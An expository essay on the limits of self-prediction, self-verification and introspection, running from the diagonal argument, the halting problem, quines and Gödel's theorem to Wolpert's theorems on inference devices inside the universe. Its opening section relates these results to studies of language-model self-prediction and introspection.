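# Physical and logical limits on self-prediction, and what they imply for AI introspection and self-verification

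## What it means for a system to predict, verify or report on itself

Logicians studied the limits of self-knowledge long before AI researchers did. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of mathematics, if it includes enough arithmetic, cannot prove its own consistency. A few years later Alan Turing showed that no single procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether the program will ever stop. The computer scientist David Wolpert has since proved a related limit for any device that tries to learn about the universe from inside it. People now ask an AI system what it would do in some situation, whether it is safe, and what is going on inside it. The theorems don't show that all such questions lack trustworthy answers, because the questions are about quite different things and each theorem rules out something specific.

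### Three different tasks

*Self-prediction* is forecasting one's own future behaviour, as a man does when he sets two alarms because he expects to sleep through the first. Language models can do this to some extent. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict how it would respond in hypothetical situations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel report in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that it predicted itself better than a second model with the same information could. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes a similar advantage in leading models that had no special training for the task.

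*Self-verification* is more demanding, because the system has to establish, by proof or by test, that it has some stated property, and the property usually covers everything it might ever do. For example, a treasurer who wants to be sure that her own procedures never let a payment go out without two signatures has to rule out every way that could happen. Knowing that the next payment will have two signatures isn't enough. An AI coding agent would face the same task if its developer asked it to show that no sequence of instructions could lead it to delete files outside its project folder. A million successful trials would support the claim, but it would still be false if a single untested sequence led to such a deletion.

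*Introspection* is a report on one's own internal states that causally depends on those states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a person who knows she is hungry without watching her own behaviour for signs of it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested for a machine counterpart. Lindsey took the pattern of internal activity associated with a known concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a Claude model's activity while the model answered a question about whether it noticed an injected "thought". The 2025 models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey added the pattern at the right place and strength.

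The causal condition matters because a self-report can be true for the wrong reason. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer (the standard design for language models) only because its training data included that description. *In-Context Neurofeedback* discusses a subtler case from Comsa and Shanahan, who found that after writing a sentence, a model could identify its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. But a different model that read the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature equally well. The first model therefore had no *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural evidence lacks.

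Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. A person may be able to report that she is hungry but not predict what she will order. Conversely, a model could predict its own answer by working it out, as it would if asked the question, without forming any description of its internal states. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility about the Binder result. A theorem about prediction therefore may not apply to introspection, and extending a limit from one task to another requires an argument.

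### Three questions to put to a limit

Impossibility theorems tend to shrink a little when one reads their exact statements. For each limit it helps to ask:

1. Does it forbid success in all cases, or only in some?
2. Does it forbid guaranteed correctness, or high accuracy as well?
3. Does it require that the answer feed back into the thing the question is about?

Even if a proof shows that no method works on every case, some method could still work on all the cases anybody cares about. Many impossibility proofs assume a perfect predictor and then exhibit one mistake, which rules out perfect prediction but doesn't establish how often the predictor is wrong.

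Feedback is perhaps the easiest of the three to overlook. Predicting an eclipse does not affect the Moon, but telling a contrary three-year-old that he will choose the red cup may lead him to choose the blue one. A system that predicts itself risks a similar effect, since its prediction is one of its own states and may influence what it does next. Many systems could avoid this by recording the forecast and never consulting it again.

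### The program that does the opposite

Most of the limits on self-prediction go back to one construction, the *diagonal argument*. Suppose that somebody offers us a program called `predict`. It takes the text of any program that outputs a single bit, and it returns 0 or 1 as its forecast of that bit. We can then write five lines of our own:

```
def contrary():
    guess = predict(my_text)
    if guess == 0:
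        return 1
    return 0
```

`my_text` stands for the text of `contrary` together with the text of `predict`, which `contrary` uses. The program outputs 1 if the forecast is 0 and 0 if the forecast is 1, so either forecast is wrong. A better predictor does not help, because we can put it into the second line and get a new `contrary` that it also gets wrong. The predictor cannot find the answer by running `contrary` either, because `contrary` starts by running the predictor, which starts by running `contrary` again, so it never produces a forecast.

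If `predict` always answers, `contrary` outputs one definite bit, and a trivial program that ignores its input and prints that bit predicts `contrary` perfectly. Every predictor fails on some program, but no single program defeats every predictor. The argument also requires `predict` to commit to an answer. If it returns "don't know" for programs of this kind, it makes no false prediction, but it no longer answers every question.

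The word "diagonal" comes from a table. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of course notes, lists all Turing machines (Turing's idealised computers) down the side and their written descriptions along the top, in the same order. Each cell holds a 1 if the machine in that row accepts the description in that column, and a 0 otherwise. If one machine could work out every cell, we could build another that reads the diagonal, where each machine is paired with its own description, and accepts a description only if its diagonal cell holds a 0. This new machine would differ from every row at the diagonal. But the table lists every machine, so the new machine cannot exist, and neither can one that works out every cell.

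Turing's result about stopping follows from the same trick, with "stop" and "run forever" in place of the two bits. The *halting problem* is to decide, given any program and any input, whether the program will eventually finish. Assume that a program `halts` does this and always answers correctly. Then write:

```
def stubborn(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True: pass
    return 0
```

The program `stubborn` takes the text of a program `p` and uses `halts` to find out whether `p` would stop if given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, `stubborn` loops forever; if no, it stops at once. When `stubborn` is given its own text, it therefore stops if `halts` returns no and runs forever if `halts` returns yes. Either way the answer is wrong, so `halts` cannot exist. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* is similar, but uses functions instead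 of programs.

This limit applies only to some cases. Software such as the T2 Temporal Prover can automatically prove that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish, and many everyday programs are easier still. The proof also allows for a procedure that is right about nearly all the programs people write and gives a wrong answer, or no answer, for the rest. It also assumes unlimited memory. A deterministic machine with finite memory must eventually either stop or return to a configuration it has been in before, so in principle an observer with enough time and storage can determine whether it will stop. The time and storage needed are often impractical, though this is a different barrier from a logical contradiction. Marvin Minsky pointed out that a machine with only a million two-state parts has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, a number about three hundred thousand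 digits long.

`stubborn` involves feedback because it acts on the answer to a question about itself. But it gets that answer from its own copy of `halts`, so nobody has to announce it. Keeping a particular forecast secret may therefore protect that forecast, but it does not make it possible to decide in general whether programs halt.

### A program can hold its own full description

`contrary` needed its own text, and it is natural to suspect that this is where the trouble lies. If a program contains a complete description of itself, the description must include the description, which must include another, and the whole thing seems to grow without limit. Some popular arguments against machine self-knowledge stop at about this point. They are mistaken, and two lines of Python from the Waterloo notes are enough to show it:

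```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

Running this program prints exactly those two lines. Programmers call such a program a *quine*, a name Douglas Hofstadter coined in honour of the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. The first line stores a template. The second line fills the gap in the template, marked `%r`, with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. The doubled percent sign prints as a single one. The program avoids the regress by using the same text once as instructions for what to print and once as material to print between quotation marks.

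Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can carry out any computable procedure on its own text. In one form of his *recursion theorem*, for any computable procedure *f* with two inputs, there is a program with code number *n* (a number that encodes its text) that, on every input *y*, does exactly what *f* does on the pair (*n*, *y*).

The proof in the Waterloo notes repeats the quine construction with machines. Let *M* be the machine that is to receive a description of the whole program. Let *R* be a machine that reads the description of any machine *N* and replaces it with the description of a longer machine, "write down the description of *N*, then run *N*". The whole program, *Q*, writes the description of "*R* followed by *M*" on the tape, then runs *R*, then runs *M*. *R* turns the description on the tape into the description of "write down the description of *R* followed by *M*,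 then run *R*, then run *M*", which is the description of *Q*. *M* therefore starts with a complete description of *Q* on the tape, along with whatever input the user supplied.

The mathematician Robert Soare, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests seeing Kleene's proof as "a diagonal argument that fails". The proof uses the same self-reference as `contrary`, but a contradiction arises only when the program also has a predictor and reverses the predictor's output. Present language models do not normally carry a readable copy of their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but a system that does is logically possible. The limits must therefore come from what it takes to work out the consequences of a description and from what the system does with the result. For example, a program can have its entire source code and still have no way of telling whether it will halt.

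### What a theory cannot prove about itself

Gödel's *second incompleteness theorem* is a limit on self-verification. In logic, a *theory* consists of axioms and rules of inference that a mechanical procedure can recognise. A *proof* in the theory is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules, so a machine can check it line by line. A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The theorem states that no consistent theory that includes a certain amount of elementary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. It holds for every such theory and does not depend on feedback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the limit applies only to proofs inside the theory itself. Mathematicians can often prove a theory consistent by other means, for example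 in a stronger theory. An internal proof would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. It is harder to say what the theorem means for a machine that must decide whether to rely on its own proofs, and Löb's theorem bears directly on that question.

### Laplace's predictor

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described a perfect predictor, which these limits seem to cast doubt on. He imagined an intelligence that knows, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the position of everything that exists, and that is vast enough to analyse these data. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know both the past and the future. Later writers called it Laplace's demon.

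Laplace was describing *determinism*, the idea that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. He put it in terms of prediction, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, determinism has no logical connection to what finite predictors inside the world can predict. Such a predictor may lack the computing power to forecast a deterministic world, and parts of a world without determinism may be highly predictable. The entry also suggests that Laplace probably had God in mind. The intelligence he imagined has no particular location, and its forecasts never reach anything in the universe.

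The situation changes when the predictor is inside the system it predicts. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if a Laplacean intelligence had to reveal its prediction to a *counterpredictive device*, which acts contrary to any prediction of its behaviour that it receives. One example is a lamp with a circuit that switches it on whenever the forecast is "off" and off whenever the forecast is "on", which makes it a physical version of `contrary`. Even if the lamp is fully deterministic, a forecaster who must reveal the prediction to it cannot be right every time, though one who keeps the prediction hidden may be.

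Wolpert's theorems concern predictors that are part of the universe, and not everyone finds them surprising. In the Scientific American article *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said the basic point had "always seemed pretty obvious" to him, and he doubted that Laplace would have disagreed. But he acknowledged that it is often useful to spell out an idea's assumptions and put everything into formal notation.

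## Wolpert's theorems on what a device inside the universe can infer

Unlike Laplace, Wolpert places the predictor inside the universe. He treats its question, its answer and the thing it predicts as features of a single history of the universe. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert 2007) develops the theory at length, and *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert 2017) restates it in simpler terms. The mathematics is simple, and most of the difficulty is in seeing what the definitions allow.

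### Histories, setups and conclusions

Let *U* be a set of possible histories of the universe. Each history covers everything that happens, everywhere and at all times, and obeys the laws of physics, whatever they are. A physical quantity is a function that assigns a value to each history. The state of the sky over Greenwich at noon tomorrow, for example, is "cloudy" in some histories and "clear" in others. *U* may exclude some physically possible histories. In Wolpert's examples, it contains only those in which the observer exists and asks a question of the right kind.

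An *inference device* is a pair of functions on *U*. The *setup function*, *X*, returns how the device is configured in a given history, which normally includes the question. The *conclusion function*, *Y*, returns the device's answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. The definition requires only that the device answer yes in at least one history and no in at least one other. It therefore covers a computer, a person with a telescope and even, as Wolpert points out, the whole universe.

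Many quantities have more than two possible values, so Wolpert breaks them up into yes-or-no questions. For every value *v* that a target quantity *T* can take, there is a *probe*, the question "is *T* equal to *v*?" The correct answer is 1 if *T* has that value and −1 if it doesn't. A display that can show any whole number from 0 to 1,000 therefore goes with 1,001 probes. Success means the following:

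> A device *weakly infers* *T* if, for every value *v* of *T*, there is a setup *x* such that in every history where *X* = *x*, the conclusion *Y* is the correct answer to "is *T* equal to *v*?"

Because the condition must hold "in every history", the device's answer is guaranteed to be correct once the device is in setup *x*. The device may need a different setup for each question, but every question must have a reliable one.

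Prediction, observation and memory all fit this pattern. A forecaster who loads weather data into a computer at nine, asks whether the sky will be cloudy at noon and answers at eleven is predicting. A photographer who sets up a camera at nine and answers at one o'clock from the noon picture is observing, and somebody who searches the camera's files a week later is using a memory. In each case the state of the apparatus and the question together give the value of *X*, and the person's yes or no gives the value of *Y*. The cases differ only in their timing, which the definition doesn't mention, so one theorem can cover all three.

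Under Wolpert's definition, a scientist has observed an event only if she can say whether it happened. He gives the example of a camera that records a tree falling in a forest but encrypts the recording in a way the scientist cannot undo. The recording depends on the tree's fall in a perfectly regular way, yet she has not observed the fall, because she cannot use the recording to say whether the tree fell.

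Control requires slightly more than weak inference. A device controls *T* if, for each probe and either answer, some setup both forces that answer to be correct and makes the device give it. For example, a heating system might bring a room to 20 degrees and then correctly report that it has done so. Wolpert includes the report because a person who forces a quantity to take some value, without being able to tell which, does not control it in the ordinary sense. Every device that controls a quantity also weakly infers it, so any limit on weak inference also limits control.

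### A universe with three histories

Wolpert's smallest example has just three histories:

| History | Setup *X* | Conclusion *Y* | Target *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *b* | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| *c* | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The target can be 1 or 2, so there are two questions. For "is *T* equal to 1?" the operator chooses setup 1, which leaves histories *a* and *c* possible. The device correctly answers yes in *a*, where the target is 1, and no in *c*, where the target is 2. As is usual in observation, choosing the setup doesn't determine the answer, just as pointing a camera at the sky doesn't determine what the picture will show.

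For the question "is *T* equal to 2?", the device can use setup 2, which occurs only in *b*, where the target is 1 and the device correctly answers no. Setup 1 would give wrong answers, because the device answers yes in *a*, where the target is 1, and no in *c*, where it is 2. The device has a reliable setup for each question, so it weakly infers *T*.

The second half of this success looks suspicious. By choosing setup 2, the operator rules out the only history in which *T* is 2, and the device always gives the same answer in that setup. Few people would say that it had found anything out. Wolpert acknowledges this. The definition requires only that a suitable setup exist, so a device can count as inferring a quantity even if its operator would associate that setup with another question and the answer is correct by accident. In an appendix to the 2007 paper, Wolpert adds the case of a scientist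 who misreads a faulty display, where the two errors happen to cancel out. The scientist and the display together still count as inferring the quantity.

This leniency strengthens the impossibility results, because a device that fails this standard also fails any stricter one that includes it. But it weakens the positive results, since a device that Wolpert proves can infer a quantity may still be useless in practice.

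### No device infers its own conclusion

The first theorem states that for every device there is some quantity that it does not weakly infer. The proof takes the device's own conclusion, *Y*, as the target. *Y* has two possible values, so there are two questions, one for each value. The first is "Is your answer yes?", which the device answers correctly whether it says yes or no. The second is "Is your answer no?" Its correct answer is 1 (yes) when *Y* is −1 (no), and −1 when *Y* is 1, so the correct answer is always −*Y*. To answer it correctly, the device would need a setup in which *Y* = −*Y*, which is impossible because *Y* is always 1 or −1.

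Wolpert calls this the first Laplace's demon theorem, and he also describes a version that looks more like an ordinary forecast. Suppose the universe is deterministic in both directions, so that two different states never develop into the same one. Someone asks Laplace a question at nine, and he settles on an answer at eleven. Under the laws of physics, each possible state of the universe at eleven in which Laplace is thinking "yes" develops into a particular state by noon, and these noon states form a set. The question for Laplace is whether the universe will be outside that set at noon. If he thinks "yes", the universe will be inside it, and if he thinks "no", it will be outside it, so he is wrong either way. The question is about the state of the universe at noon, and the states in the set can be listed without mentioning Laplace.

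Extra help doesn't exempt Laplace from the theorem. Wolpert notes that even if the program loaded into a prediction computer already contained the correct answer, the conclusion its user drew from the output still wouldn't be guaranteed to be correct. The theorem also covers past events, so it applies to memory as well as prediction. And it applies to groups of devices. If Laplace built more demons to handle the questions the first one fails on, and an overseer to choose among them, he and they would together form another device that reaches a final conclusion, with the same limits.

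Every device has some quantity that it cannot infer but, as with `contrary`, which quantity that is depends on the device. Wolpert proves that if there are at least three possible histories, some device can infer any given quantity. The proof relies on the lenient definition of inference, which always lets the operator pick a history in which the target does not have the value in question and have the device answer no.

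Popular accounts have tended to lose this distinction. Scientific American reported that "quantities exist that cannot be ascertained by any inference device" inside the universe, whereas the theorem shows that each device has some quantity it cannot infer. Live Science's *Why There Can't Be a Theory of Everything* advised physicists to "call off the search". By a theory of everything, physicists mean a statement of the fundamental laws. Wolpert's theorem limits what a device inside the universe can be sure of, whatever the laws are, so it does not stop anybody from discovering those laws and writing them down. The physicist Philippe Binder suggested more mildly that researchers could hope for a "theory of almost everything", but this also confuses knowing the laws with inferring every fact.

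### What a device can infer about itself

The first theorem is easy to misread as showing that a device can have no reliable information about itself. A made-up device shows that this doesn't follow. It has three setups, each of which occurs in exactly one history:

| Setup *X* | Conclusion *Y* |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 |

The device answers no in setups 1 and 2 and yes in setup 3, so it weakly infers its own setup. For the question "is your setup 1?", the operator chooses setup 2, and the device correctly answers no. For "is your setup 2?", the operator chooses setup 1, and the device again correctly answers no. For "is your setup 3?", the operator chooses setup 3, and the device correctly answers yes. As the theorem requires, the device does not infer its own conclusion. If the question is "is your answer no?", the device falsely answers no in setups 1 and 2 and falsely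 answers yes in setup 3.

This combination is strange because the setup fixes the conclusion. A person who knew that the setup was 2 could see from the table that the answer was no. Weak inference does not carry over from one fact to another like this. Wolpert observes that a device may have reliable setups for "is *T* equal to 1?" and for "is *T* equal to 2?" but none for "is *T* equal to either 1 or 2?" The made-up device is an example, because "Is your answer no?" amounts to "is your setup either 1 or 2?", and the device has no reliable setup for that question.

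This success is limited, because the device never correctly says yes about setup 1 or setup 2. It can only deny being in one of them while it is in another. Still, the example shows how far the theorem reaches. No device can infer its own conclusion, or a quantity that varies in step with that conclusion, like the state of the world in Laplace's noon question. But the proof gives no reason to think that a robot cannot infer other facts about itself, such as its battery charge or the speed of its wheels.

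### Two devices that try to infer each other

Whether two devices can cover each other's blind spots depends on how independent they are. Two devices are *distinguishable* if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Wolpert compares this to a limited kind of free will, since how somebody sets up one device doesn't restrict the setup of the other. *New proof reveals fundamental limits of scientific knowledge* (Marshall, 2018) illustrates the idea with two scientists, Bob and Alice, who have unlimited computing ability and can each consider any question, whatever the other is considering.

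Wolpert's second theorem states that no two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other's conclusions. Call the devices (*X*, *Y*) and (*X′*, *Y′*), and suppose that each does infer the other. The proof then takes three steps:

1. The first device has a reliable setup *x* for the question "is the other's answer yes?" In every history with that setup, *Y* = *Y′*.
2. The second device has a reliable setup *x′* for the question "is the other's answer no?" In every history with that setup, *Y′* = −*Y*.
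3. The devices are distinguishable, so some history has both setups. In that history *Y* = *Y′* = −*Y*, which is impossible.

In the version with people, somebody asks Bob whether Alice will be thinking "yes" at eleven o'clock, and asks Alice whether Bob will *not* be thinking "yes" at eleven. There are four possible outcomes:

| Bob's answer | Alice's answer | Who is right |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Bob |
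| yes | no | Alice |
| no | yes | Alice |
| no | no | Bob |

Exactly one of them is right each time. Neither is being contrary, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them will be wrong.

The proof requires the two devices to be distinguishable. Suppose that two lamps share one switch. With the switch at A, the lamps are either both on or both off, and with the switch at B, exactly one of them is on. Each lamp is a device whose setup is the position of the switch and whose answer is "yes" when it is on and "no" when it is off. Position A asks each lamp whether the other is on, and position B asks whether the other is off. Both lamps always answer correctly, so they infer each other. The theorem does not apply because the lamps are not distinguishable, since one can never be in setup A while the other is in setup B.

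### Inference in one direction

The second theorem rules out mutual inference, but a device may still infer another that cannot infer it in return. Wolpert's example is a grid of particle pairs. Each pair has a purple particle and a yellow one, and each particle's spin points up or down. A two-by-two grid is enough:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | purple up, yellow up | purple down, yellow down |
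| Row 2 | purple up, yellow down | purple up, yellow down |

Each cell of the grid is one history. The purple device's setup is the row, and its conclusion is the purple spin, with "up" meaning yes. The yellow device's setup is the column, and its conclusion is the yellow spin. Any row can occur with any column, so the two devices are distinguishable.

The operator of the purple device can learn whether the yellow spin is up by choosing row 1, where the two spins always match, or whether it is down by choosing row 2, where they are always opposite. The purple device therefore infers the yellow one. The operator of the yellow device can choose only a column, and each column contains one matching pair and one opposite pair, so he can't reliably infer the purple spin from the yellow one. A larger grid doesn't help him as long as it has a row of matches and a row of opposites, because every column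 crosses both.

By the first theorem, the yellow device cannot infer its own conclusion either, but the purple device infers that conclusion without error. An outside observer may therefore have a guarantee about a system that the system cannot have about itself. There are also things the observer cannot infer, though a third device may be able to.

Wolpert proves that three devices can infer one another in a circle, with the first inferring the second, the second the third and the third the first, even when any two of them are distinguishable. He also shows that such a circle is impossible if all the setups can combine freely, so the three setups must be linked in some way. For example, each device might have a two-position switch, with the third switch up exactly when the first two differ. Any two switches can then be in any combination of positions, but some combinations of all three are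 impossible.

The second theorem also applies to self-prediction because, as Marshall explains, Wolpert's theory counts the same scientist at two different moments as two different devices. Suppose a machine keeps a perfect record of its answers. On Monday somebody asks it, "Will you answer yes on Tuesday?" On Tuesday somebody asks it, "Did you answer no on Monday?" If it answered yes on Monday, the truthful answer on Tuesday is no. If it answered no on Monday, the truthful answer on Tuesday is yes. Monday's forecast is wrong either way, even though the machine isn't designed to contradict it and only reports its record accurately.

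If people can ask a machine anything on either day, it cannot be guaranteed both to report its past answers correctly and to predict its future ones correctly. But if Tuesday's questions are limited to the capitals of Europe, the machine never has to report on Tuesday what it said on Monday, and this theorem no longer prevents it from perfectly predicting on Monday what it will say on Tuesday.

### Emulating a whole device

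Weak inference concerns the value of a single quantity. A computer that emulates another does more, because it can work out what the other would produce from any input. Wolpert's counterpart to emulation is *strong inference*. One device strongly infers another if, for every setup of the second device and every question about its conclusion, the first device has a setup that forces the second into the given setup and guarantees a correct answer to the question.

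Wolpert uses a device that predicts the weather to explain why an emulator's setup must fix the setup of the device it emulates. To test whether a computer emulates this device, an engineer would feed the device some weather conditions and check whether the computer's output matched the device's prediction. If we count feeding in the conditions as part of the computer's setup, then the computer's setup fixes the device's setup.

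Strong inference is much like one Turing machine emulating another. A device that strongly infers another can weakly infer everything the other can. If A strongly infers B and B strongly infers C, then A strongly infers C, which doesn't hold in general for weak inference. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if they don't meet the distinguishability condition that the corresponding result for weak inference requires.

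Suppose, for contradiction, that A and B strongly infer each other. Then for any setup *r* of B, A has a setup *s* that forces B into *r* and guarantees that A's answer is the same as B's. Because B also strongly infers A, B has a setup *t* that forces A into *s* and guarantees that B's answer is the opposite of A's. In any history where B has setup *t*, A has setup *s*, so the two answers are both the same and opposite, which is impossible.

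For a given set of devices and quantities, Wolpert then defines a *universal device* as one that strongly infers all the other devices in the set and weakly infers all the quantities. By the result just proved, there can be at most one. He calls this, together with the second demon theorem, a "monotheism theorem", a name he says is somewhat tongue in cheek. He told the mathematics magazine Plus that "there cannot be two gods, both of which can perfectly observe everything". Since a device at a later time is a different device, a universal device could be universal at only one moment. Marshall reports that Wolpert jokingly calls this the "deism" theorem, because it allows for a deity that knew as much as could be known when the universe began, but never again.

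The theorem does not establish that a universal device exists, and such a device would be more limited than its name implies. The list of quantities it can infer cannot include its own conclusion, because the first theorem would then apply. A device that can infer each of the other devices may also be unable to infer all of them together. One-way emulation, by contrast, is widely possible. Wolpert proves that if each setup of a device occurs in at least three histories, some other device strongly infers it.

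### What the theorems assume

Wolpert's results hold even in a finite universe with classical physics and no chaos. They therefore don't depend on the reasons sometimes given for why the future is unpredictable, such as the growth of small disturbances, quantum randomness or the limited speed of computers. They also hold if signals can travel faster than light and if the device can compute things that no Turing machine can. This takes them beyond the halting problem. A machine that could decide whether any ordinary program halts would escape Turing's theorem about ordinary programs, but there would still be questions about its own conclusion that it could not answer correctly.

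Like the argument about `predict`, the theorems assume that the device always gives an answer. They also count a device as inferring a quantity only if its answers are certain to be correct. It fails if, for even one question about the quantity, every setup allows at least one history in which the answer is wrong, however unlikely that history is. The results change considerably when Wolpert introduces probabilities and allows errors.

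### Whether this is only the liar paradox

Critics can fairly object that Wolpert's theorems resemble the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), which has been known since antiquity. Wolpert himself describes many of the proofs in his 2007 paper as "higher order" versions of the Cretan liar paradox, or of the diagonal argument that Georg Cantor used to compare infinite sets. In the 2017 paper he calls the proofs of the demon theorems "almost trivial" and says the interest lies in what the definitions imply about knowledge and the world.

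The comparison with the liar sentence fits the proofs better than it fits the results. The liar sentence can't consistently be called true or false, and philosophers still disagree about what to do with it. A device's answer is a physical event, and it is simply wrong. The liar sentence also has to refer to itself, whereas the theorems apply even to devices that can't represent themselves or register what their questions mean. They require only that the device's conclusion and the target vary together across the possible histories in a way that prevents correct inference.

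Wolpert's definitions avoid several objections to a less formal argument by Josef Rukavicka. In the version recounted in *Laplace's Demon (2014)*, a post on a computer science blog, a person acts like the counterpredictive lamp. She asks a machine whether she will watch television or listen to the radio this evening, then does whichever it did not predict. The post objects that the machine might need more than a day to predict one day ahead, and that the argument assumes she is free to defy the prediction, which is much of what is in dispute. Several readers added that the machine might not reveal its forecast. None of these objections applies to Wolpert's first theorem, which sets no deadline, needs nobody to make a free choice and does not require the device to announce anything. The second theorem replaces Rukavicka's assumption of free choice with an exact condition on setups.

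A more practical objection is that nobody would ask the unanswerable questions. Jeroen Mostert, commenting on the post, wrote that few people would mind if a demon that predicted the stock market perfectly could not handle paradoxical predictions. Wolpert concedes much of this, writing that the limits are unavoidable but "often they are not relevant", since we usually care about a particular set of quantities, not all of them.

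The complaint seems largely right about the first theorem, because the proof has to tailor the unanswerable question to the device. It is weaker against the second, because people do want to know what a rival, a colleague or a machine will conclude, and the other party may want to know the same about them. If their setups are independent, they cannot both be guaranteed to be right about each other. But one of them can be, and the theorem does not rule out the other being right most of the time.

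## Inference with errors allowed, and knowing that one knows

How often two devices can both be right about each other depends on how we score a device that makes mistakes. Weak inference counts a single possible error as failure, so it can't measure partial accuracy. Wolpert therefore gives each history a probability and replaces the all-or-nothing test with a measure called *covariance accuracy*.

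### Scoring a device that makes mistakes

Take one question and one setup. A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as −1, so the expected score is the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong. It is 1 if the device is always right, 0 if it does no better than a coin toss and −1 if it is always wrong. A device that is right 75% of the time scores 0.5. For each question about the target, one takes the setup with the highest expected score, and then averages over the questions. In symbols, if the target *T* has *n* possible values,

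> accuracy = (1/*n*) × the sum, over all values *v*, of the maximum over setups *x* of E[*Y* · δ<sub>*v*</sub>(*T*) | *X* = *x*]

Here E is the expected value, and δ<sub>*v*</sub>(*T*) is the correct answer, 1 or −1, to "is *T* equal to *v*?" If every history has nonzero probability, an accuracy of 1 is the same as weak inference.

The average gives every question equal weight, even one the operator rarely asks. Wolpert mentions a stricter alternative that uses the device's score on its worst question instead. He rejects mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, because a device that always gave the wrong answer could get a top score. A listener could learn the truth by reversing its answers.

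A device's accuracy on a yes-or-no quantity cannot be below 0. Accuracy is averaged over the questions "is it yes?" and "is it no?", and a setup that makes the device wrong about one, say 80% of the time, makes it right about the other equally often. Accuracy can be negative when the quantity has more possible values. On a four-valued quantity, a device that almost always says yes, whatever its setup, is wrong about three of the four questions, so its accuracy is close to −0.5.

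### A device's accuracy about its own answer

Now suppose the target is the device's own answer. As in the proof of the first demon theorem, the device is always right about "is your answer yes?" and always wrong about "is your answer no?", so it scores 1 on the first question and −1 on the second. Under any probability distribution, these scores average to 0, the lowest possible score for a yes-or-no quantity.

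Noise does not help the device infer its own answer. It may change how often the device answers yes, but the question is about that same answer. A noisy copy of the answer is no easier to infer. If the copy differs from the answer 10% of the time in every setup, the device scores 0.8 on one question and −0.8 on the other, which again averages 0. To do better, its answer would have to match the target more often in one setup than in another.

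An accuracy of 0 can be misleading here, because the device always answers one question correctly and the other incorrectly, rather than guessing. The result concerns only the answer the device is giving at that moment. Researchers who test whether a language model can predict itself normally ask about its answer to some other question, and this calculation doesn't limit how accurate those predictions can be.

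### Two devices that are nearly always right about each other

Mutual inference is quite different. The second demon theorem says that two distinguishable devices cannot both be guaranteed to infer each other's answers, but Wolpert shows that their accuracies can both be as close to 1 as one likes. His example has sixteen histories. Two of them have probability *a* each, six have probability *b* each and the rest have probability 0. With *b* = 0.01 and *a* = 0.47, and with Alice and Bob operating the devices, it comes to this:

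| Alice asks whether Bob's answer is | Bob asks whether Alice's answer is | Probability | Their answers | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 94% | the same | both |
| yes | no | 2% | opposite | Bob |
| no | yes | 2% | opposite | Alice |
| no | no | 2% | opposite | both |

Alice asks "is Bob's answer yes?" in 96% of histories and is right in 94 out of every 96 of them, for a score of about 0.96. When she asks "is Bob's answer no?" she is always right, for a score of 1. Her accuracy is the average of the two scores, *a*/(*a* + *b*), or about 0.98, and Bob's is the same. A smaller *b* brings both accuracies closer to 1.

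All four combinations of questions are possible, so the devices are distinguishable and the theorem applies. One of them must therefore be wrong whenever their questions differ, which happens only 4% of the time.

Allowing errors also weakens a positive result. When no errors are allowed, a device that strongly infers (emulates) another can weakly infer everything the other can. Wolpert shows that high accuracy does not carry over like this. In one version of his example, a device has an accuracy of 0.99 about some target. Its emulator has four setups that let it track the device's answers without error, but these occur in only 1% of histories, and in those histories the device is at chance about the target. In the other 99%, the emulator is in a fifth setup, where its own answers about the target are right half the time, so its accuracy is 0.

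### When the two setups are independent

Distinguishability requires only that every combination of setups be possible, even if some are extremely rare. Statistical independence is stricter, because it means that knowing one device's setup does not change the probabilities for the other's. Wolpert proves that if each device has two equally likely setups, and the two devices' setups are independent, then the product of the two accuracies is at most 1/4.

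Alice and Bob's questions show why. Each of the four combinations in the table now has a probability of 25%. Both can be right in the half of histories where they ask the same question, but exactly one is right in the other half, so their chances of being right add up to at most 150%. They might each be right 75% of the time, so that each has an accuracy of 1/2 and the product is 1/4. Or Alice might always be right while Bob is right half the time, which gives accuracies of 1 and 0.

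They could avoid most of this conflict if their choices of question were not independent. Suppose each still asks each question half the time, but they ask different questions in only 2% of histories. Both can then have an accuracy of 0.98.

The strong restriction depends as much on the even split as on independence, which Wolpert presents as what restores it. Suppose Alice and Bob choose their questions independently, and each asks "is the other's answer no?" only 4% of the time, as in the table. They then ask different questions in about 8% of histories. Each can have an accuracy of 0.96, and the product of their accuracies, about 0.92, is the most that Wolpert's general formula allows in this case. Independent devices can therefore be very accurate about each other if both nearly always ask the same question.

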